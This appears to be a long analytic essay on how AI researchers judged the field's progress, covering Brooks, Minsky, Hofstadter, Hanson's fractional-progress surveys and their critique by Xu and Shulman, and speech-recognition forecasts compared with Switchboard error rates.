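Rodney Brooks, who became head of MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, also thought that the field had taken a wrong direction. "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more," he wrote, and he described what had replaced it as a "retreat into specialized subproblems". The remark comes from a paper he published in 1991, but Communications of the ACM quotes it next to his appointment, which makes it look like a verdict on the late 1990s. His argument was already circulating by November 1987, when a journal received a reply from the philosopher David Kirsh, *Today the earwig,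 tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991). Attendance at AI conferences had peaked about a year earlier. Brooks was objecting to what researchers worked on during a boom, so the remark is poor evidence of a slump.

It was fair as a description. Minsky likewise wrote on his 2008 slides that progress had been rapid until around 1980 and that the field had then split into specialties.

Some of Brooks's colleagues hoped that the separate pieces of intelligence would one day fit together. *Intelligence without Representation*, a later history named after Brooks's paper, quotes his view that human-level intelligence was too complex and too little understood for anyone to divide it into the right pieces. He wanted to start with whole creatures, however simple. A 1960s robot such as Shakey built a model of its surroundings, planned a route through it and only then moved. Insects get about well with tiny brains,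 so Brooks built robots that responded directly to what their sensors picked up. The approach was a commercial success. By the early 2000s, iRobot, the company he founded with his students, had millions of robotic vacuum cleaners working in people's homes.

Brooks's doubts about dividing intelligence into separately built parts look good now. Today's language models are each a single network that learned grammar, facts and reasoning from the same examples, not a combination of programs that separate groups had perfected. His remedy, building intelligence in robots, has fared less well, because those networks had no bodies. Kirsh had argued that perception, learning and control all need internal representations, which Brooks hoped to do without. Another reply, *Intelligence without Robots*, held that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient for studying intelligence. It proposed that researchers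 instead build programs to act inside operating systems and databases, where experiments cost less and need less specialised skill. Models now work in such environments, installing software and updating customer records.

Minsky despised Brooks's remedy. In rick++'s discussion, he called university robotics an "epidemic" that wasted students' time on loose connections and worn joints. The two leading MIT figures agreed that the field had shrunk its ambitions, but each regarded the other's cure as part of the problem. Their views can be cited together as evidence that AI had stalled, but not as support for a particular remedy.

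### The quarrel over method in 2006

Researchers met at Dartmouth College from July 13 to 15, 2006, to assess the fifty years of work since a small group gathered there in the summer of 1956 for the research project that gave artificial intelligence its name. Their forecasts for human-level AI differed widely, but much of the argument was about method.

Eugene Charniak, who worked on language, said that statistics had taken over his field "because it works". The mathematician David Mumford described the whole half-century as one in which probability gradually replaced brittle logic. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", still favoured logic, as did Ronald Brachman, who reminded the audience of an idea in the 1956 proposal, that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules. Pat Langley thought that both camps had moved too far from psychology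 and that AI would have to go back to studying how people think to reach human level.

Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author, pointed out that statistical methods could by then translate between Arabic and English with reasonable accuracy, even though nobody on the research staff spoke Arabic. This was hard to reconcile with the belief that a program can only know what its builders put into it.

Neural networks had a small part in the more than three dozen talks and events. Simon Osindero described more powerful networks that he was developing with Geoffrey Hinton. Six years before AlexNet, participants were still debating how useful such networks might be.

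Charniak and Mumford described the recent past correctly, and their position has held up better than the others at the meeting, since neural networks also estimate their parameters from data. But neural networks, which eventually prevailed, differ somewhat from the method that had replaced logic in the 1990s. Their weights have no documented meaning, unlike the numbers in Pearl's networks, which stand for something an expert can check. Pearl has dismissed current systems as "just fitting a curve to data", according to Communications of the ACM.

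Langley's claim is harder to judge because it concerns what human-level AI will require, and people disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived. Still, the advances since 2006 count against the claim, because they came mostly from people who were not trying to imitate human psychology. Logic did not enable machines to use language, though it remains indispensable in programs that check mathematical proofs.

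The audience did not flock to Osindero, and had no good reason to. His early results were promising, but his method had a long record of disappointment, and Norvig had a working translator. Nils Nilsson told the meeting that there were many routes to the summit, which was sound advice when nobody there could yet tell which ones would reach it.

### Hofstadter's change of mind

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds, machines and self-reference. In a June 2008 interview, he said that thirty years of slow progress in AI had not disappointed him. He would have been extremely upset if machines had come anywhere near human intelligence, because that would have suggested that human minds were not deep, and he was glad there was still a very long way to go.

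Hofstadter was relieved that AI was slow, while most others who called it slow were complaining. His relief gave him a motive to underestimate progress, but his description was accurate, because no program of 2008 came close to the flexible thinking he had in mind.

By 2023 Hofstadter was no longer relieved. He told Amy Jo Kim in *Doug Hofstadter*, a podcast interview, that he had expected it to take hundreds of years to make anything remotely like a human mind. He traced this expectation to the 1960s, when he learned to program and found that one typing error could ruin everything. AI seemed to him the art of making very rigid systems behave as if they were fluid. Then machines won at chess and Go, translated, answered hard questions and wrote poetry. He found it traumatic when "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing".

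He had been astonished that anything deep could come out of a language model, because these models are feed-forward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output. Minsky was similarly suspicious of such networks. On his 2008 slides, he used "non-recursive Neural Networks" as his example of researchers hiding the limits of their work. Both men underrated these networks, although chatbots run them in a loop of sorts, producing text one fragment at a time and adding each fragment to the input for the next.

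Hofstadter's change in 2023 was mainly in what he said publicly, and his views had begun to shift long before. He told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that in about 1993 he wrote an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?", on whether intelligent machines would count as our descendants. A few years later he changed the year in the title to 2093, and in 2025 he was wondering whether to make it 2033. A title isn't a forecast, but these suggest that he had already taken four centuries off his expectations in the 1990s, well before he spoke of a very long way to go. *Douglas Hofstadter Changes His Mind on Deep Learning and AI* adds that he had been voicing fears in private since at least 2014, while criticising the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 in public.

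His retraction carries some weight because it was hard for him to make, but it does not prove that human-level AI is here. In the same interview, he mentioned a chatbot's "proof" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, which is false for *n* = 1. Asked how soon machines would eclipse people, he said that part of him thought five years, part thought twenty, and part had no idea.

Few researchers have reviewed their earlier judgements as openly as Brooks, though Roger Schank did so on the 1984 panel. On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a set of dated predictions, and he has scored them every year since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) discusses what he nearly got wrong and what he missed. Later that year he stopped using the long tables, explaining in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the dates were getting sparser and many things had gone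 in directions nobody expected. These posts do not revisit his remark about subproblems, which he had not dated and so could not score.

Hofstadter and Schank both took back a projection. Neither said that the programs of his youth had been better than he thought.

### Are famous quotations a fair sample?

All these statements come from well-known people, and most survive because somebody found them striking, so they are a poor guide to what researchers in general believed. For example, imagine there were 1,000 AI researchers in 2003, each of whom made one remark about the field's progress, with 900 saying it was advancing steadily and 100 saying it had stalled. If journalists and historians repeated one in five of the gloomy remarks and one in a hundred of the contented ones, a reader would come across 20 gloomy quotations and 9 contented ones. The reader would conclude that about 70% of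 researchers were pessimists, when only 10% were.

Minsky's "brain dead" remark was quoted around the world, while his praise for pattern recognition and expert systems did not spread beyond an online discussion group. Hindsight also affects which quotations people remember. The 1997 remark that Go might take computers a century and the 2010 claim that speech recognition was dead probably owe some of their fame to later events.

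But some of the gloom came from researchers themselves. David Brée's 1994 remark about "thrashing around" was never famous, and it survives because Haigh helped write a profile of Brée's group and later became a historian. The profile is useful evidence because Haigh chose the group before anyone knew how AI would develop. Two of the group's seven members worked on neural networks, and during the interview they argued with a colleague so devoted to logic that he thought "AI" should stand for "automated inference". One department is a tiny sample, but its members already had much of the disagreement that emerged at Dartmouth twelve years later.

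A fair sample would choose documents by a rule that does not depend on their contents. It could include every AAAI presidential address between 1990 and 2010, the preface to every edition of the leading textbooks, and the report of the panel on long-term AI futures that AAAI convened in 2009. Readers would then sort each passage into description, explanation or projection, preferably with names and dates removed to reduce the effect of reputation and hindsight.

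Such a sample would also be biased, probably towards optimism. Society presidents need to encourage members and reassure funders, and few people write a textbook about a subject they believe is making no progress. Minsky complained at Dartmouth that too many AI researchers published only their successes, and in his slides he accused them of concealing limitations to keep their investors. If he was even partly right, official documents lean towards optimism and newspaper quotations towards pessimism, and the typical opinion lay somewhere in between.

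The space given to a subject in textbooks is further evidence, and it can be measured without interpreting anyone's tone. Russell and Norvig gave neural networks one of the 27 chapters in the 1995 first edition of their textbook. That shows how much attention they thought the subject deserved, but not how fast they thought it was moving.

How quotations are selected matters less when judging whether a single statement was correct. Minsky's claim about dogs and cats was wrong in April 2008 no matter how many people agreed with him. But selection matters a great deal for claims about what AI researchers as a group believed. Even a large collection of quotations can't support such a claim unless somebody asked people the same question without knowing in advance how they would answer.

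## Surveys asking how far a subfield had come in twenty years

In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson began asking AI researchers he met how far their own subfield had come in the past twenty years, as a share of the distance from where it stood at the start of that period to human-level ability. The answer is a fractional progress estimate. *AI Progress Estimate* (Hanson 2012) gave his own answer, and he added other people's, with dates, until 2017. About fifteen experts took part. Hanson met them at conferences and private meetings, so they are far from a random sample, but he recorded their answers years before anyone could judge them with the hindsight of 2026.

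Hanson was an AI researcher at Lockheed and then NASA from 1985 to 1993. Probability was so unusual in AI then that when he presented a paper on it in 1991, someone in the audience asked how it could be AI if it used maths. In 2012 he went back to Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), the conference that probability specialists had founded to have somewhere to publish, and found that the mathematical approach had become dominant. He thought researchers were working on roughly the right mix of problems, and doubted that even a perfect mix would have much more than doubled their speed.

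Hanson's own estimate for the areas he knew was 5–10% in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. Over thirty years he even saw a slowdown, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book had been such a big advance. The fifteen years that Stuart Russell called "very exciting" began with that book, while Hanson's twenty years began just after it. This is one reason two well-informed people could describe the period so differently.

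### Fifteen answers and a formula

It takes one line of arithmetic to turn such an answer into a forecast. If a field covers a fraction $f$ of the distance in $T$ years and keeps the same pace, the whole journey takes $T/f$ years, so the time left is

$$\text{remaining years} = \frac{T}{f} - T$$

An answer of 5% gives 20/0.05 − 20 = 380 years, and an answer of 10% gives 180 years. The last column of this table applies the formula to each answer, counting from the year the person gave it.

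| Year | Who | Subfield | Covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Several people at UAI | Probabilistic reasoning | 5–10% | None | 180–380 |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given | Over 1,980 |
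| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language | 20% | Not given | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | 0 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | Not given | 380 |
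| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in last 2–3 years | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in last 5 years | 180 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | 0 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in last 5 years | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

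Peter Norvig, whose answer doesn't fit into the table, told Hanson in 2014 that speech recognition and translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years. He also said that search engines had become far better than people at finding relevant pages, but that deeper question answering still had far to go.

Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe a great many centuries, "at current rates of progress". His estimate assumed that this pace would continue, and he had no separate argument that it would.

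Specialists in neighbouring areas disagreed a good deal. Constraint satisfaction means finding values that obey a set of rules, as in a timetable without clashes. Faltings and Kautz said programs had been at or past human level at this for twenty years, while Rossi put constraint reasoning at 10%, with progress slowing. They may have had different tasks in mind, since a program easily beats a person at filling in a timetable once somebody has written down the rules, but working out which rules a school would be willing to bend is much harder. Cardie and Kautz, who both rated language, differed by a factor of two. Meese studies early vision in people, so he may have been rating what scientists know about the eye and brain, which is weak evidence of progress in machines.

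In 2013 Hanson added that he wanted people to rate their field as researchers had defined it twenty years earlier, because with hindsight anyone can draw a field's boundary around whatever happened to succeed. This was a good precaution against this bias, but it also means the survey tends to miss advances from outside the old boundaries, including those that mattered most after 2012.

### Where the figure of 372 years comes from

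*Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, by the research group AI Impacts, reduces Hanson's list to a median of 372 years from 2020 to human-level AI (HLAI). A 5% answer from 2012 implies exactly this figure, because 5% in 20 years means 400 years in all, of which 28 had passed by 2020. A 10% answer from the same year would imply 172. People who answer in round numbers can hardly tell 5% from 10%, so the median looks far more precise than it is.

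The calculation assumes that each subfield keeps its average pace and that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. Hanson thought the second assumption was too optimistic. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a later post on his blog, he put the typical subfield two to four centuries from human level and most of them further off still. Both versions of the calculation assume that subfields advance separately. Their past rates are a poor guide if one method can advance many of them together, which is roughly what happened. A single model can now translate text, answer questions about it and describe photographs.

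The pages on AI Impacts' site also seem to contradict each other about acceleration. The summary of *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) reports that only one person saw any, in the slowest-moving subfield, while the later page gives 44%. AI Impacts first published the earlier page on December 29, 2014, when only Dollar had reported a speed-up. Kelley, Kautz and Legault answered in 2015 and 2016, and AI Impacts added them to the table without updating the summary. In the later count, four of the nine people who answered (44%) said faster, three said the same and two said slower. Another six gave no answer or perhaps never got the question.

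All three people who addressed the pace in 2012 reported no change. The three who reported a speed-up in 2015 and 2016 placed it within the previous two to five years, which is when deep learning took off. Nine answers can't prove much, but they hint that by 2016 the pace of the 1990s and 2000s was ending. The median doesn't reflect this, because a 5% answer counts the same with or without recent acceleration.

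### The larger survey of 2016

AI Impacts asked a similar question in its 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Respondents named the area they had worked in longest and how long they had worked there. They then estimated how far the area had come since they started, as a fraction of the distance from that starting point to software with roughly human-level ability at the area's tasks.

$T$ was the length of each person's career in the area, whereas Hanson had used a fixed twenty years. AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 answers, leaving out those that put progress in an area at 100% or more.

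| Group | People | Median years left, from 2020 | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the 2016 survey | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| Under 10 years in the area | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| Hanson's respondents | About 15 | 372 | 2392 |

Two-thirds of the people in the 2016 survey (67%) said progress in their area was accelerating.

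Experience clearly affects these judgements. Hanson had proposed examining its effect, since he had asked only people with twenty years' experience. AI Impacts suggests that newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen, or that most of the progress may have been recent, so that veterans average it with slower years.

The second explanation is that progress accelerated, in which case nobody need be mistaken. Imagine a field that covered 2% of the distance between 1996 and 2006 and another 8% between 2006 and 2016. Someone who joined in 1996 has seen it cover 10% in twenty years, and at that rate the remaining 90% would take another 180 years. Someone who joined in 2006 has seen it cover 8 of the remaining 98 points in ten years, and at that rate the rest would take about 112 years. Both have described the field correctly, but both forecasts are too long if the acceleration continues.

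Even among veterans in the 2016 survey, the figure was well under half of Hanson's. There were only eight of them, so the difference could be due to chance. It could also reflect the later date or the choice of fields, because the survey covered machine learning and left out areas such as analogical reasoning and knowledge representation.

Another of the survey's findings is less reliable. AI Impacts reports a median of 32 years for people who named a broad area such as "deep learning" and 44 for those who named a narrow one. This is odd, because machine learning as a whole shouldn't reach human level before its parts do. The reported group sizes don't add up either, since 69 broad answers and 70 narrow ones make 139, out of a total of 107. Someone may have copied a figure into the wrong place, as 69 is also the number of people with under ten years' experience.

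The overall median of 36 years matches the same survey's result from asking directly for a date, though other wordings of that question gave different results. The match is less reassuring than it looks, because the two figures would have differed if the sample had included more veterans.

### Xu and Shulman's objection

In 2021 Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, argued that Hanson's extrapolation leads to an absurd conclusion. Extrapolating from the last twenty years of progress means assuming that everything behind it will continue too, including growth in computing power. The compute available for AI research had grown about a thousandfold in those twenty years. Continuing that trend for 372 years, or 18.6 twenty-year periods, would multiply compute by $1000^{18.6}$, or about $10^{56}$.

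Their more careful estimate separates the price of computing from the money available to buy it. They took the price of a calculation to fall tenfold every 7.7 years and the world economy to grow by 3.5% a year. Over 372 years this gives

$$10^{372/7.7} \times 1.035^{372} \approx 10^{48} \times 10^{5} = 10^{53}$$

times as much compute for the largest training run. The language model GPT-3, which they took as the frontier, had needed about $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. The largest run in the 2390s would then use $10^{76}$.

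Xu and Shulman knew that nobody could build such a machine. Physics sets a minimum energy for each irreversible step of a calculation, and even at that minimum, all the energy that has ever reached the Earth would be far too little to run it. The figure is also far larger than any reasonable estimate of the computation that evolution used to produce human beings, so they argued that human-level intelligence can't require that much. It would have been larger still if they had included the growing share of the economy that goes to AI.

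Xu and Shulman suggested interpreting the researchers' percentages through an analogy with savings. Suppose someone invests $1 at 10% interest a year and wants $10 billion. After about 217 years the saver has $1 billion, a tenth of the goal, and the linear formula gives a total time of about 2,174 years. But the saver needs only about 24 more years, because money growing at 10% a year increases tenfold in that time. The forecast of the total time is about nine times too long, even though the saver was right about having a tenth of the money.

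A saver who measured progress in tenfold increases would estimate the time needed more accurately. Getting from 1 dollar to 10 billion dollars takes ten such increases. The first takes 24 years, so the saver would estimate 240 years in total, which is about right. On this scale, the saver is 90% of the way there at 1 billion dollars.

Nobody told Hanson's respondents whether to measure progress by ability or by something like multiplications by ten, and his estimate of centuries is doubtful either way. If they were thinking of ability, as a saver thinks of dollars, and ability grows faster as resources multiply, the remaining 95% could go much faster than the first 5%. If they were thinking of multiplications, the formula works only as long as the resources keep multiplying, which leads back to $10^{53}$.

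Xu and Shulman thought the first reading was more likely. They pointed out that a human brain has less than ten times as much tissue as a chimpanzee's, and that chimpanzees appeared more than 99% of the way through evolution's history. Yet few people would rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as 90% of the way to human level. Most of the progress seems to come near the end if it is judged by what a system can do.

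The objection has limits. Compute might stop growing, and AI could then advance more slowly than before and take centuries after all. But anyone who believes this needs a reason other than an extrapolation of the past twenty years. It's also possible that compute was never what held the field back, and that researchers with unlimited machines still wouldn't have known what to run on them, though this view was easier to defend in 2012 than it is now.

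The shorter forecasts have a similar problem. The veterans' forecast of 142 years implies about $10^{43}$ operations, which Xu and Shulman called more arguable but still extremely high. The forecasts of three or four decades rely on years when the compute behind the largest models was growing about tenfold a year, which the world could not have afforded for another thirty years.

### Hanson's defence of the method

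Xu sent Hanson a draft and got no response. Hanson's other writing does suggest what he might have said.

In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson measured the distance to human-level AI in doublings of the world economy. The economy doubles about every fifteen years, so it would double twenty times in three centuries, growing about a millionfold. He pictured innovation as a ladder that all industries climb together, with each step multiplying what they can do. On this view, it is not strange that human-level AI should need vastly more of everything, including computers. Hanson also wrote that better hardware drove part of AI's progress and that he expected hardware to improve more slowly in future. Slower improvement would lengthen the wait and avoid the impossible machine of the 2390s, but progress would then not keep the constant pace that the formula assumes.

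Hanson defended the survey more directly in AI Impacts' interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He agreed that people asked when AI will match humans usually say forty or fifty years, but he didn't think they should be believed. When survey respondents were asked when most people would lose their jobs, their answers were about twice as far off, although computers that could do everything more cheaply ought to take those jobs. Hanson blamed the way people think about distant, abstract things. People asked whether they will have a happy marriage say of course, but they start to see the difficulties when asked whether a particular relationship will survive next week. Researchers who have worked on the same hard problems for twenty years see the difficulties too, and Hanson considered that a more reliable basis for a projection.

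He has a point about inconsistent answers, and researchers can more easily answer a question about their own work than one about the whole future of AI. But the obstacles they know well are those facing current methods. The computer-vision experts who thought 60% accuracy at telling cats from dogs would be hard to beat also knew their problem well.

Hanson's method is also an example of what he calls the outside view, which assumes that things will go as similar things have gone before. He noted that demonstrations had amazed people in every AI boom, and that each time they had been wrong to think the goal was near. Recent forecasts give this approach mixed support. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events,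 had underestimated it most. AI experts did better, as Hanson would expect, but they also underestimated it.

In the 2019 interview he attached a condition to his argument: "If the regime would change, then past experience is not relevant." By "regime" he meant the kinds of problems, tools, people and incentives in the field. The tools had changed a great deal by then, and three of the people he asked in 2015 and 2016 had told him that progress had recently sped up. He judged that AlphaGo, the program that had recently mastered Go, was no bigger a jump than earlier ones in computing.

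Hanson's forecast has since come somewhat closer. *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written after GPT-3 appeared, gave a median date of about 2150, whereas even a 10% answer from 2012 would have implied 2192. He wrote that he had left graduate school in 1983 because a wave of AI demonstrations convinced him that machines were about to overtake people, and that he had learned his lesson. He was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not come within thirty years and offered to bet on it. He preferred to measure progress by how much the world paid for AI compared with human workers, a share that was very small and rising very slowly.

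The published outline of a February 2024 interview on the podcast Cognitive Revolution has a heading about achieving full human-level AI "in the next 60-90 years", close to another about a pause in innovation lasting several centuries. Headings are weak evidence of his opinion, but if the first does give his estimate, it puts the date between 2084 and 2114, much sooner than the 372 years that people still attribute to him.

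### The answers against the systems of 2025 and 2026

The formula can be checked now, because a constant pace also implies where each field should be today. Mitchell's estimate of 5% in twenty years is 0.25 percentage points a year, so by the end of 2026 analogical reasoning should have covered about 8.5% of the distance from its starting point in 1992. By the same date, Cardie's estimate for language should have risen from 20% to about 33%, and Dollar's estimate for grasping should still be under 2%.

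**Analogical reasoning.** Mitchell had worked with Douglas Hofstadter on Copycat, a program that solved puzzles such as "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *ijk* change to?" The usual answer is *ijl*. In the early 2020s, someone tried ten such puzzles on one of OpenAI's language models and found that it got nine right. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on several kinds of analogy, including letter strings.

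Mitchell was not convinced, and she and Martha Lewis gave language models the same letter puzzles in made-up alphabets, with the letters reordered or replaced by symbols. To continue a string, a solver had to look up which letter came next in the new order. People still did well, but the models' scores fell sharply, which suggested that the models had been relying on the familiar alphabet. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in a list, a known weakness of these models. They also reported that GPT-4 solved the puzzles about as well as people once it could write and run a short program to count.

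The two sides disagree about whether the models have a general ability or one tied to familiar material. This matters to anyone who wants to rely on the models, and letter puzzles are only a small part of analogy. But both sides were comparing the models with ordinary people and arguing over how far the comparison held, which suggests that the field had covered more than 8.5% of the distance to human ability.

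The projection has failed most plainly in language. Models now write, summarise, translate and answer questions about almost any text, including the "deeper" questions that Norvig thought were far off. Testers have largely moved on to mathematics, programming and office work, because it is hard to think of an ordinary language exercise that the models fail. The models still produce dull work, such as the literature course one made for Ethan Mollick, and show poor judgement, as in Epoch AI's tests. But a figure of 33% would be right only if dull prose and poor editorial judgement made up two-thirds of the gap between a 1993 language program and a person.

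At a constant pace, Kautz's lower estimate of 10%, given in 2016, would put the field at about 15% now. But he had noticed that progress was accelerating, so it would be unfair to judge his estimate by that extrapolation.

Shanahan's 10% for knowledge representation is hard to score. The field worked on ways to write facts down so that a program could reason with them, as Douglas Lenat's Cyc did. Language models hold an enormous amount of knowledge, but in their weights rather than as written facts. The 10% may still be about right for the old project, though it was far too low as a forecast of how much machines would know. Hanson's rule of rating fields by their old definitions leaves out this kind of progress.

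**Robotic grasping.** Dollar's low estimate has held up better than the others, at least as a comparison between fields. Robots have become much better at picking things up. In May 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, a warehouse robot with a sense of touch, and said it could pick and stow about 75% of the types of items in its warehouses at speeds comparable to its workers'. That is hard to reconcile with "under 2%". But a warehouse is a controlled place, people are still needed for the other quarter of item types, and taking something off a shelf is easier than much of what hands do, such as buttoning a shirt.

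Dollar also said that his field was speeding up, and he never endorsed the two-thousand-year estimate that the formula gives for his answer. His field's ranking was sound. Among the fields with a clear present-day test, the respondents put constraint solving first, language second and grasping last, and most people would rank them the same way today.

The demonstration that most impressed Hanson at the 2012 conference was Video In Sentences Out, a system that tracked the people and objects in a short clip, matched their movements to a verb, and built a sentence around it. Human judges compared 2,247 of its sentences with the clips. They found 601 (26.7%) true and only 178 (7.9%) about something important in the clip. Hanson called this "actually pretty impressive", given the difficulty of the problem, and took it as a sign of steady progress with a long way to go.

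He was right about the difficulty, but within about three years researchers were training neural networks to turn video frames into sentences without hand-built steps in between. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.8% on Video-MME, a test with four-way multiple-choice questions about videos up to an hour long, where guessing would score 25%. That score isn't directly comparable with the 2012 system's, because choosing an answer is easier than composing a true sentence. Still, the 2012 system got three in four sentences wrong when describing short clips of simple actions, while its successors can correctly answer most questions about videos as long as an hour.

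## Speech recognition: five surveys of researchers set against measured error rates

Speech recognition offers a stricter check on researchers' judgement than any field on Hanson's list. In five surveys between 1997 and 2021, specialists estimated when the same twelve statements about the future would come true. Over roughly the same years, laboratories tested their programs on recorded telephone conversations and published the error rates. The specialists pushed their predicted dates back fastest during years when the error rate was falling quickly.

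### How a recogniser worked and how to count its errors

A recogniser of the 1990s searched for the words $W$ that best accounted for a recorded sound $A$. It scored each candidate by multiplying two probabilities:

$$\text{score}(W)=P(A\mid W)\times P(W)$$

The first is the chance that someone saying those words would produce that sound, and the second is the chance that anyone would say those words.

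The first number came from a hidden Markov model. It represents each speech sound as a short chain of states, usually three, for its start, middle and end. The program cuts the recording into slices a hundredth of a second apart. At each slice the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next, so the same chain can match a slow speaker and a fast one. Each state has statistics describing what the sound should be like at that point. The states are "hidden" because the program receives only the sound and must infer which state it came from.

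The second number came from an n-gram model, a table of word counts like those IBM had taken from its legal documents. It gives the probability of each word based on the one, two or three words before it. *Rest in Peas* (Fortner, 2010) gives an example in which "serve as the inspiration" is ten times as likely as the similar-sounding "serve as the installation". If the sound fits "installation" three times better, the recogniser still picks "inspiration", by ten to three.

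IBM had worked on speech since at least 1961, when its Shoebox machine recognised the ten digits and a handful of other words, according to *Intelligence is not Artificial*. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM later did much to establish the statistical approach, and by the 1990s nearly everyone combined hidden Markov models with n-grams. Neither represents grammar or the meaning of words. Fortner quotes an IBM researcher's well-known boast, "Every time I fire a linguist my system improves."

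The standard score is the word error rate. A scoring program lines up the recogniser's output with a careful human transcript and counts three kinds of mistake:

$$\text{word error rate}=\frac{\text{substituted}+\text{deleted}+\text{inserted}}{\text{words actually spoken}}$$

Suppose someone says "well I think it was a good film" and the program writes "well I think it is good film now". The program substituted "is" for "was", dropped "a" and added "now". Those three errors in eight words give an error rate of 37.5%. Dropping "a" counts as much as dropping "not", so two transcripts with the same error rate can differ a good deal in usefulness.

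### Five surveys at one workshop

In 1997 Roger Moore, a speech researcher now at the University of Sheffield, gave twelve statements to people attending a workshop on Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding (ASRU). They ranged from "More than 50% of new PCs have dictation on them" to "No more need for speech research". For each statement, people gave the year they thought it had come true or would come true, or answered "never". Moore repeated the survey every six years, adding statements until there were thirty. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) reports the results of all five surveys. The last row of the table below leaves out two of the original twelve statements, for reasons that follow.

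| | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 81 | 105 | 127 | 61 | 21 |
| Median year, twelve repeated statements | 2010 | 2020 | 2028 | 2025 | 2030 |
| Years ahead of the survey | 13 | 17 | 19 | 10 | 9 |
| Answered "never" | 17% | 22% | 28% | 17% | 2% |
| Answered "never", ten statements | 8% | 13% | 17% | 8% | Under 1% |

The 1997 answers were so pessimistic that attendees at the workshop worried about how funding agencies would react, and they agreed not to publish them. By 2003 they felt more secure, and Moore published both sets of results in 2005.

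Between 1997 and 2003 the median date moved back ten years, and by 2009 it had moved back another eight. It was thirteen years away in 1997 and nineteen years away in 2009. Moore (2011), in *Progress and prospects for speech technology*, concluded that progress "is perceived as slow" and that the future seemed no nearer than before. The 2009 survey found no link between optimism and time spent in the field.

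The trend turned in 2015. In their paper on the first four surveys, also called *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, Moore and Marxer suggested that the causes were the launch of Apple's voice assistant Siri in 2011 and the growing effect of deep learning. They describe the 2021 results as a dramatic increase in optimism, but the "never" answers support that description better than the dates do. The median date moved from 2025 in the 2015 survey to 2030 in the 2021 survey, so the expected wait fell only from ten years to nine.

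"Never" answers are also ambiguous. Two of the twelve statements were half in jest, and together they produced most of the "never" answers in 1997. One said that speech research would become unnecessary, which a researcher could reject without being pessimistic about speech recognition. The other said that people would miss work because they were hoarse from talking to computers, and would buy keyboards as an alternative. The last row of the table averages the reported shares for the other ten statements. The average still rises and falls, but by about half as much. Some of the remaining "never" answers also had nothing to do with the technology. In 2015, 41% said that booking flights by talking to a machine on the telephone would never be normal, and several explained that websites did the job better.

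The 2021 survey is weak evidence on its own. Only 21 people answered, despite a large online attendance, so each person accounts for almost 5% of any result. The 2% of answers that were "never" amount to about six out of 252. The share of respondents willing to give their names rose from 11% to 62%, which Moore and Marxer take as a sign that people answered with care. It could equally mean that the few who answered were the most confident people in the field.

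The 1997 entry for automatic subtitles on television is inconsistent. Both papers give the median as 2010 but describe it as three years after the survey, which would be 2000. The median in the 2003 survey was 2012, so the forecast moved back by only two years if 2010 is right, but by twelve if 2000 is right. Nothing else here depends on this entry.

### The Switchboard record

Switchboard is a collection of telephone conversations from the early 1990s in which pairs of strangers discuss a set topic. The conversations were hard for machines to transcribe because people hesitate, mumble, correct themselves and run words together. *Learning string edit distance* reports that in the summer of 1996 speech recognition technology got more than 45% of the words wrong on Switchboard, but under 5% when people read aloud.

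| Year | System | Word error rate | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | IBM | 43% | Early Switchboard test |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3% | 2000 evaluation |
| 2004 | IBM | 15.2% | 2004 evaluation |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% | 2000 evaluation, Switchboard part |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% | Same |
| 2017 | IBM | 5.5% | Same |
| 2021 | IBM | 4.3% | Same |
| 2022 | IBM's 2021 system, rescored | 2.3% | Same, with a corrected transcript |

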